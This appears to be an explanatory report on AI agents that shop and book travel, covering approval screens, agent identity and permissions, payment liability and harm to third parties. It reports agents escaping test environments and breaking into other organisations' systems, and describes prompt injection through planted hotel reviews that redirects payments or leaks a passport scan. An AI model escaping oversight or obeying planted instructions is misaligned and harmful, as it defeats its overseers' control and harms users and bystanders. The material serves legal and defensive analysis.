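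Better approval screens may help as well. An agent might be allowed to move a passport scan into a folder and to share that folder with outsiders, but doing both would give them the scan. A user who approves each step separately may not notice this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested screens that show the combined consequence. They were associated with fewer unsafe approvals and faster decisions than a log containing the same evidence, though the sample was too small to establish the difference in approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

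None of these studies directly tests whether people protect themselves better when they approve only large or irreversible actions. Some experienced users already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer who leaves most coding to auto mode but reviews comments before the agent sends them to colleagues. Another engineer checks every step when an agent works on systems that customers depend on. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

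The case for leaving routine actions to automatic checks is stronger, because a program, unlike a user, doesn't tire after 50 prompts. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

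An automatic check could approve the Lisbon agent's searches and leave the user to approve the hotel payment. A useful approval screen would show the dates, the price of 408 euros and whether the user could get a refund. It would also show that a similar room was listed for 36 euros less and that only the hotel's own description says it is closed. The user could then check with the hotel before paying.

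## How can a shop or website tell whose agent it is dealing with?

A shop can reliably identify an agent only if the agent's developer cooperates, for example by having the agent sign its requests. Otherwise the shop has to guess from the visitor's behaviour. It needs to know whether the visitor is an agent, who runs it, which user it acts for, and what that user has allowed. A hotel may be certain that OpenAI runs an agent but not know whether the guest agreed to pay 408 euros.

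### What a shared login tells a shop

Many agents log in with their user's password or work in a browser where the user is already logged in. The shop then receives the same password or session code it would get from the user. It can tell which account is in use, but not whether the user, an agent or a thief is using it.

A password also doesn't limit what an agent can see or do in the account. An agent that logs in to buy socks can usually see old orders and saved addresses too. To shut the agent out, the user may have to change the password, which affects every other device and program that uses it.

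Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. A developer can identify an agent there, but anyone can copy the name of a well-known agent, so the string doesn't prove which agent sent the request.

### Access tokens

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without giving it the password. For the Lisbon agent and its user's calendar, it works like this:

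1. The agent's software sends the user to the calendar company's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants. These permissions are called scopes.
2. The user logs in there and approves, for example, reading events but not changing them.
3. The company issues an access token, a code that stands for this user, this app and these scopes. It often expires within hours, but the software can usually renew it.
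4. The agent sends the token with each request. If it tries to delete an event, the company refuses.

The token identifies the app, because developers normally register their apps in advance. It doesn't show whether a person or a language model chose the action. Scopes also tend to be broad, so permission to send email rarely limits who may receive it. An extension to OAuth can add details such as an amount, if the service supports it.

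OAuth is very widely used in late 2026, including by Google, Microsoft and Slack for connected apps. It helps less at shops that give outside apps no way to place an order, because an agent there has to use the web pages as a person would.

### Signed requests

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check whether an agent is on Visa's list of approved agents. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent uses its private key to sign a text made from parts of its request. The shop rebuilds that text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's matching public key.

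VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that the shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry. The request also carries data that can help the shop recognise a returning customer, and can include payment details. Its "agent intent" field indicates only that the agent is there to get product information or make a purchase, so the shop still doesn't know the user's budget.

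There is no reliable public count of shops that check agents' signatures. Visa's *From bot to buyer* mentions more than 175 million locations, but those are places that accept Visa, whether or not they check signatures.

### Signed records of what the user allowed

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses the fourth question. It links three signed layers, much as AP2 links its mandates. The card issuer first confirms that a card belongs to the user. The user then signs limits on purchases and names the agent's key, and the agent signs each purchase. A shop or bank can follow the signatures back to the issuer and check the purchase against the limits.

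Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1. PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* reports that Mastercard released the specification with sample software, but had not yet released the tools for using it with Mastercard's own agent payment service. Usage figures for late 2026 are also missing for this method, so OAuth is the only one of the three that is clearly in wide use.

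| Method | Is it an agent? | Who runs it? | Which user? | What has the user allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password or session | Unknown | Unknown | The account, but not who is using it | No stated limits |
| OAuth token | Only if the site knows that the app is an agent | The registered app | The account that approved access | Usually broad scopes |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, an approved one | The registered agent | Sometimes, through customer data | Little beyond an interest in browsing or buying |
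| Verifiable Intent | Yes, if the agent's key signed | Whoever holds that key | The cardholder | Specific limits, such as an amount |

### Passing authority on

Least privilege also applies when one agent hands a task to another, and no agent should pass on more authority than it has. The lowest spending limit and the earliest expiry time in the chain of agents should apply. OAuth's token exchange extension lets software trade a token for a narrower one.

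Suppose that at noon the Lisbon user signs a permission for their agent to spend up to 410 euros on a hotel by 18:00. That agent asks a travel company's agent to make the booking and gives it a limit of 380 euros and a deadline of 14:00.

| Attempted booking | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 372 euros at 13:30 | Accepted | Within both permissions |
| 408 euros at 13:30 | Refused | Over 380, though under the user's 410 |
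| 372 euros at 14:20 | Refused | Too late, though the user's own permission is still valid |

Narrower permissions can still allow overspending in total. If the user's agent gives the same permission to two travel agents, each can book a room for 372 euros. Each booking passes its own checks, but the user pays 744 euros. To prevent this, one party, such as the wallet, has to deduct every payment from the shared 410-euro budget.

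### Taking authority back

Expiry is the simplest way to end an agent's authority, because it works even if everyone forgets about the permission. Ending it early is harder. If the user disconnects an app at 12:10, the app can no longer renew its token. But a one-hour token issued at noon may keep working until 13:00 if the site checks only the token's expiry time. A site can prevent this by asking the issuer at every request whether the token is still valid, but this takes time and lets the issuer see each visit.

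Signed records have a similar weakness, since the user can't delete copies the agent has already sent. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but the list helps only if shops check it. Some credentials also last a long time. According to Legal Context Protocol, a website on rules for agents, the identity layer of Verifiable Intent lasts about a year, so the permission for one trip needs its own, much shorter limit.

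Cancellation also has to reach every agent in the chain. If the Lisbon user cancels the original permission at 13:00, the travel company's agent still holds a permission that looks valid until 14:00. Whoever checks that permission must also check that the user's original one is still valid.

### Can sites detect agents that do not identify themselves?

Sites can detect some agents. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, cite research showing that browsing agents behave differently enough from people to be told apart. They also cite evidence that challenges, the tests sites use to keep out bots, do not reliably stop agents.

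In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, an agent that Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that people who sent Muse to shop there began seeing a notice about an unauthorised agent. This shows that Amazon can detect at least some agents that do not identify themselves, but not how many it misses. A small hotel has far fewer engineers to work on detection, and each false alarm could turn away a paying guest.

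Websites usually tell bots to stay out with robots.txt, a file that lists unwanted programs by name. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave Amazon no name to list. Even when an agent has a name, its developer can ignore the file, which is only a request.

Developers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because sites often turn away programs that identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchant sites with two test programs that openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, though the sample had only 35 travel sites. A well-known agent might fare better than an unfamiliar test program, and the sample included only merchants that two payment processors name as clients. Still, an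 AI agent that books travel could lose access to many of the sites it needs if it identified itself.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether a site can exclude an agent that its customer has chosen. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the agent was not welcome. Identifying the agent in the user-agent string would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

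Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. An earlier case seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Comet's agent from the shop, finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

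The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using the agent.

The court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough without the site's, because that question arises only if Perplexity "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove this. The ruling is also limited to the facts of the case. It may not protect an agent like a dot, whose browser runs on a cloud computer rather than the user's own machine, because the developer's equipment contacts the shop.

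Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. The block on Muse also relies on contract law, since the notice cites the conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted. The August ruling expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through such terms. A customer's permission may therefore protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim even if the customer breaks a contract with the shop by using the agent.

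### Privacy and the power to exclude

With a signature naming OpenAI, the German wiki's volunteers would have known whom to contact about the agents' posts. They would not have needed any individual user's name, and a hotel doesn't need one when an agent is comparing its prices.

Identity schemes can reveal more than that. Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* gives a loyalty number and a device identifier as examples of data an agent may pass to a shop. If the Lisbon agent sent these to twenty hotels, all twenty could record the user's interest, though only one would get the booking. It would be better for the agent to name its operator while browsing and identify the user only when it books.

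Mastercard's design uses selective disclosure to limit what each party learns. The holder of a signed record can reveal some parts of it and hide others. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the login-standards group FIDO Alliance, describes separate views for the shop and the card issuer. For instance, the issuer could check the 410-euro limit without the hotel learning how much more the guest was willing to pay.

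Whoever keeps the list of trusted agents gains power over who can trade. Any developer can create a signing key, but shops that accept only agents in Visa's registry would shut out developers Visa had not approved. A large shop can also use identification to exclude competitors. Digital Watch reports that critics fear disclosure rules will protect Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, from competition. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the Perplexity case, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use hacking law against smaller toolmakers.

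Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a reasonable argument for telling a shop that an agent is visiting, but a weaker one for letting a dominant shop refuse every agent except its own. Several competing registries that publish their reasons for rejecting an agent would make it harder for one company to decide which agents customers may use.

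### A verified agent can still be a hijacked one

Prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its signing keys. If an injected instruction in a hotel review misleads the Lisbon agent, its software still signs requests correctly, and the shop sees an approved agent with a real user and a valid permission. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) notes that Verifiable Intent proves a cardholder authorised an agent, not that the agent is trustworthy. Pico was promoting a product meant to fill that gap, but the distinction is sound.

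Because a key shows only that someone has it, *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two further checks. The first uses biometric data to confirm that the owner is operating the agent, which would expose a thief who had copied the key. The second is a mathematical proof that the agent is running its registered program, which would expose an attacker who had replaced the software. The proof does not reveal private settings.

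Lin and colleagues also argue that verifying the user prevents attackers from hijacking an agent to make purchases. Verification does stop a stranger from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't stop the model from reading and following instructions planted in a hotel review, because the rightful owner started the task and the registered program is still running exactly as written.

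## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

When an agent makes a mistake with an honest seller, its user usually bears the loss. If the seller lied, the user has a good claim, which is much easier to enforce after paying by credit card than by bank transfer. The law is least clear when an attacker has hijacked the agent, because liability under payment rules depends on whether a person authorised the payment.

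### Who has to honour the agent's contract?

Software is not a legal person. It can't own money or be sued, so the law has to attribute its acts to a person or company. If a human assistant books a hotel room without permission, the hotel can sometimes recover its loss from the assistant. When an AI agent does the same, the loss has to fall on the user, the seller, the agent's provider or one of the companies that handle the payment.

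American law has long accepted contracts made by software. The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing (the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's version). A hotel booking made by an agent is therefore not void just because the user never saw it.

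Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official commentary treats a person's software as a tool, so its acts count as the person's own. One example is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a preset level. The Lisbon agent has far more discretion, but the drafters expected that AI might one day let software act autonomously and left courts free to adapt.

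The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, upholds a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Whether the action is attributable depends on other law.

UETA also has a rule on mistakes, but it covers only a person's own error in dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a user types "2 rooms" instead of "1" on a hotel's automated booking page, which has no confirmation step. The user can get out of the booking if they report the error promptly, return anything they received and haven't benefited from it. If the user's own agent books two rooms, the ordinary law of mistake applies instead. Courts generally enforce the contract unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be grossly unfair. A hotel that receives a normal-looking booking for two rooms has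 no reason to suspect a mistake.

Consumers in the EU can cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right would help a user whose agent ordered the wrong shoes, but it would not help with the Lisbon trip, because it does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

### When has the user authorised a payment?

A user can owe a hotel money under a contract and still have a right to a refund from the bank, because payment law has its own tests.

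| Rules | Payments covered | When a payment is unauthorised | Most the user normally loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Z (US) | Credit cards | Someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card, and the cardholder got no benefit | $50 |
| Regulation E (US) | Debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts | Another person without actual authority started the transfer, and the consumer got no benefit | $50 after a prompt report, more after a late one |
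| Second Payment Services Directive (EU) | Cards and bank transfers | The payer did not consent in the form agreed with the payment company | 50 euros, but everything after fraud or gross negligence |

Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, according to the definition in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, the consumer is fully liable even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission they were given. If the same rule covers agents, a user who allowed 400 euros would bear the whole loss from a transfer of 600.

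The CFPB's comment does not mention AI, and an agent is not a "person". But treating the agent as a tool would not help the user either, because the user would then have made the transfer personally. Under either reading, the user pays for the agent's own mistakes.

Regulation Z depends more on whether someone appeared to have authority to make a purchase, and state law decides whether they had that authority. A user who lets an agent shop with a saved card may give sellers good reason to believe its purchases are authorised.

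In the EU, the bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and a record showing the correct login is not necessarily enough. A face scan on a screen showing the amount and payee is strong evidence of consent. The position is less clear if the agent pays alone with its user's login. The bank could argue that the user never consented but was grossly negligent in sharing the login, in which case the user would still bear the loss.

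### Why a hijacked purchase fits neither category

Suppose an instruction planted in a hotel review makes the agent send 600 euros to a stranger. The payment resembles theft because the user never wanted it, but it also resembles a payment by a helper who exceeded their authority, since the agent used a login the user had given it.

The CFPB's comment treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the login from the consumer through fraud or robbery. This might cover an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing the login and then uses it, but an attacker who only changes what the agent does never obtains the login. The bank could therefore bear the 600-euro loss in the first case and the user in the second.

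The user can argue that the attacker made the transfer, using the agent as a tool. The bank can reply that the user gave the agent access, and that the bank can't tell a hijacked agent from one following the user's instructions. The bank's argument is closer to the wording of the rule, but the user's fits its purpose better, since the user is no more to blame than someone whose card was stolen.

If the agent paid by credit card, who bears the loss may depend on who received the money. A thief who planted the instruction knows the user did not agree, so the thief can't rely on the agent appearing to have the user's authority. An honest shop could rely on that if the hijacked agent bought 600 euros' worth of gift cards there and had them sent to the attacker.

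An approval screen is meant to prevent losses, but it can also make the money harder to recover if a loss happens anyway. If a dot's user sees the fake hotel's name and total and approves the wallet payment, the user has probably authorised it in law, even though a planted instruction led the agent to that hotel.

### Three ways to lose 600 euros

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon from 12 to 15 March, and the agent pays 600 euros for a room without asking for approval. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under current rules.

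| What goes wrong | Credit card | Bank transfer | Payment that cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request and books May at an honest hotel | User | User | User |
| A planted instruction sends the money to a fake hotel | Probably the fake hotel or the company that processed its card payments | Unsettled, but US rules lean towards the user | User, unless someone catches the thief |
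| A real hotel lies about the room it is selling | Hotel | User, until the hotel pays | User, until the hotel pays |

**The agent misreads the user.** The hotel kept a room free in May and did nothing wrong, so the user has no strong legal claim against it, but can ask to change the dates or rely on the cancellation terms. This is fairly settled for credit cards and bank transfers in the United States, but less certain in Europe if the agent paid without any approval that the bank recognises. The user could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but the provider's terms probably limit the claim.

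**A planted instruction redirects the payment.** A user who paid by credit card can seek a refund in two ways. They can argue that the payment was unauthorised, though it is unsettled whether such a payment counts as unauthorised. Even if it was authorised, they can dispute the charge because the fake hotel never provides a room. American law lets cardholders dispute charges for services they did not receive, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. That deadline could pass before the user arrives in Lisbon, but card networks generally count from the date the service was due.

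A user who pays by bank transfer has no comparable right to a refund for a room that was never provided, so getting the money back depends on whether the payment was authorised. Most cryptocurrency payments give the user even less protection, since no bank can reverse them. An OpenClaw agent with its own wallet could put its owner in this position.

**The seller deceives the agent.** If a hotel advertised a sea view and the room faces a wall, a user who paid by card can dispute the charge because the room was not as described. The card network takes the money back through the hotel's payment company. If the user paid by bank transfer, they have to pursue the hotel directly, perhaps in a foreign court, because the money went to the intended recipient.

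The dispute is harder to win if the hotel lied about a different room, for example by claiming that its cheaper one was closed, because the room the user paid for still matches its description. A buyer can normally cancel a contract induced by a false statement, but usually has to show that they relied on the statement. The law is unsettled on whether an agent's reliance counts as its user's.

### How card networks handle disputes

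Visa groups disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer complaints such as non-delivery. If an agent makes the wrong hotel booking by mistake, the dispute fits none of these categories well, because the card was genuine, the amount was correct and the hotel provided what was booked.

American Express is the only card provider that protects users against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). For other cards, Kiplinger compares using an agent to giving another person the card, so the bank treats a wrong purchase as authorised.

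In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911 describes a grey zone in which an agent stays within its permissions but buys something its user would not accept. His company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells help with such disputes, but the earlier example of the hotel with valid signatures and a false claim shows that the problem exists.

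Signed records such as AP2's mandates could settle some of these cases. If the user signed a limit of 410 euros and the agent paid 600, the record supports the user's case. If the agent instead booked the wrong month for 400 euros, the record supports the hotel, because the price was within the limit and the user had signed no limit on dates.

Merchants don't know who is liable either. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior managers at British online retailers, calls liability an unresolved question. Far more of the retailers are paying attention to the issue than feel they have the standards or guidance they need.

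### Banks warn about agents, then change their terms

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the banks' report as finding that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". They also warned that agents could steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent that chooses a bank transfer to save its user 5 euros may give up the user's right to recover 600 euros.

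The banks proposed that agents disclose their involvement in a transaction, that companies be more open about how agents make decisions, and that customers' data get better protection. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose which services they use.

Within weeks, several large American banks had restricted outside agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America said it would keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

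In November, Citi changed its online terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, explains that a customer who gives an agent a login authorises everything the agent does with it, even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. If the login leaks, Citi also treats what the thief does as authorised. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, cover transactions that the customer did not want or intend.

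Courts may not enforce these terms. The federal statute behind Regulation E bars contracts from waiving the rights it gives consumers, and Citi's terms make an exception where the law requires one. The banks may argue that no right has been waived, because the customer authorised the payment. That argument is plausible when the agent makes a mistake, but much weaker when a thief uses a leaked login, since the customer never gave the thief access. According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested the terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California has begun to examine whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

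### What the agent's provider owes

AI providers' standard terms let users recover little. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Meta's general terms had a similar cap, and Anthropic's counted only payments from the previous six months.

Under such a cap, a user who had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, well short of 600 euros. A user of a free agent such as Muse could recover at most $100. Either user would first have to prove that the provider was at fault. However, the terms predate Dots and Muse, and a provider can add a guarantee for a particular product. European consumer law can also invalidate unfair terms.

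### Why the Air Canada case does not settle the buyer's side

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

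A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada case would help a user whose agent relied on a false answer from a hotel's chatbot, because the hotel could not blame its software. It does not show who pays when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. Air Canada chose what to put on its website and could correct it, while the user of a dot can't inspect or retrain the model. Moffatt personally read the answer and relied on it, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether software can rely on a statement for its user. It also did not have to decide whether the company that built the software should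 share the loss. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

### Who should bear the loss?

The case for making users pay is that they choose the agent, set its limits and benefit from its work. It gives them a reason to set a budget and check the dates, and lets an honest hotel trust a booking. This works for mistakes that a user could reasonably have prevented, but badly for planted instructions that the user never sees. Studies suggest that people miss many unwanted actions even when an agent asks for approval.

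Providers can improve the model and see errors across many users. They could also spread the cost of a rare loss by charging every user a small fee. For example, at an invented error rate of one purchase in 1,000 and a loss of 600 euros per error, covering every loss would add 0.60 euros to the cost of each purchase. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, which strengthens the case for making Meta cover some of the failures.

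However, covering users' losses in full would encourage some of them to be careless or to describe a change of mind as an agent's error. Providers might respond by making agents ask users to approve everything. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw may have no company behind them to pay.

Merchants should pay when they lie, since they control their own descriptions. Charging an honest hotel for a misunderstanding between a user and an agent would be unfair. If merchants had to cover these losses, more of them would probably block agents.

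Banks can spot unusual payments and already refund many victims of fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. But a bank doesn't know what the user asked the agent to buy, so it can do little when the agent misreads the request.

The fairest division would therefore depend on the cause. Sellers would pay for losses caused by their false claims, and users would pay for purchases that match what they asked for. If the agent clearly misread the request, the user would bear a small amount of the loss and the provider would cover the rest. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the bank could refund the user first, since the user is the least able to investigate the attack, and then recover part of the money from the provider. This division would require a reliable record of what the user asked for, what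 the agent read and what it bought. The provider holds most of that record and would have a financial interest in how others interpret it.

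## Who is responsible when an agent harms someone else?

People harmed by an agent can bring a claim against whoever attacked it, used it, deployed it, built it or supplied its tools. They usually have to show that that party was careless or sold a defective product, and courts have barely begun to apply either standard to agents. The most prominent legal action so far comes from governments and concerns agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, not personal assistants.

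### Who could have prevented the harm?

Suppose the Lisbon user is travelling with a friend, whose passport scan is in the user's inbox. A travel company built the agent on another company's model. An instruction planted in a hotel review leads the agent to send the scan to a stranger, who takes out a loan in the friend's name. Sorting this out costs the friend 3,000 euros.

| Possible defendant | What they could foresee | What they could have done | Why a claim may fail |
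|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The theft, which was the aim | Not planted the instruction | The friend may never find the attacker |
| User | That the inbox held other people's documents | Disconnected the inbox, or required approval for outgoing mail | Few users know how these attacks work |
| Deployer (the travel company) | That strangers can write reviews | Limited the agent's access and checked what it sent | It can't retrain the model |
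| Developer of the model | That some injections would succeed | Trained and tested the model better, and warned deployers | It did not choose what the agent could access |
| Tool provider (the booking site or email service) | That agents would read reviews and send mail | Screened reviews, or offered narrower permissions | Its tool worked as intended |

The friend never accepted the travel company's or the developer's terms, so the liability caps in them don't limit this claim. But in the United States, a federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, which would make the booking site hard to sue.

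Some products have fewer possible defendants because one party fills two roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys a dot, so it can't blame another company for how the developer's and deployer's parts fit together. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both its user and its deployer.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations' agents interact. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If the travel company's agent and the hotel's agent each do something reasonable but together cause a loss, the victim may be unable to show that either company was at fault.

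### Where existing law fits badly

To win a negligence claim, the friend would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. American judges sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a check on outgoing mail lowers the chance of a 3,000-euro leak from one task in 50,000 to one in 500,000. The check would prevent an average loss per task of:

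3,000 × (1/50,000 − 1/500,000) = 0.054 euros

If the check costs 2 cents per task, leaving it out looks careless. But these figures are invented, and a court would struggle to find real ones because nobody knows how often attackers target agents. There is also no settled standard of care for agents.

A defendant could argue that the attacker caused the loss. That argument is weaker when the attack was foreseeable, and researchers have publicly warned about indirect prompt injection since 2023. A bigger obstacle may be that many courts don't compensate strangers for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the victim could lose the case even after proving carelessness.

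Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit Florida filed in June, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The suit concerns a chatbot, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help people harmed by agents.

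The friend would then have to show a defect. A model that resists 99.8% of attacks is not obviously defective, and American courts often ask whether a safer design was practical. The friend could point to CaMeL, the design that stops outside text from adding steps to an agent's plan, but the developer could reply that agents complete fewer tasks with it. The court would have to decide how much usefulness a developer should give up for safety.

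A third approach treats the agent like an employee. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. But this rule applies only if the employee broke a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. Applying the rule to agents would also make users pay for mistakes they could not have prevented, while the company that trained the model might pay nothing. If the agent is treated as a tool instead, the user is normally liable only for their own carelessness.

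### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove their claim, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others share the blame. In the passport case, the travel company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent sent the scan on its own, but it could show that it had limited the agent's access and tested the agent against known attacks.

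### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and makes two legal claims.

The first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring, but removed protections during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. States have traditionally used this claim against things like pollution and blocked roads, so the court will have to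 decide whether it also covers the risk that agents will break into computers.

Bonta argues mainly that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. Bonta blames the company's decisions, so the argument does not depend on what the agents intended.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

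In a response quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards, and says it will keep working with Bonta's office. That other labs have the same problem supports the case for industry-wide rules, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

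California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much higher total by counting each misleading statement, or each person who received one. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might still matter more than the penalties.

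The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The latest development reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) is a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated the allegations.

Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. That law generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, so although AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, the nonprofit may still have to show what the company itself knew.

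### Does the EU AI Act cover agents that escape from a test?

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

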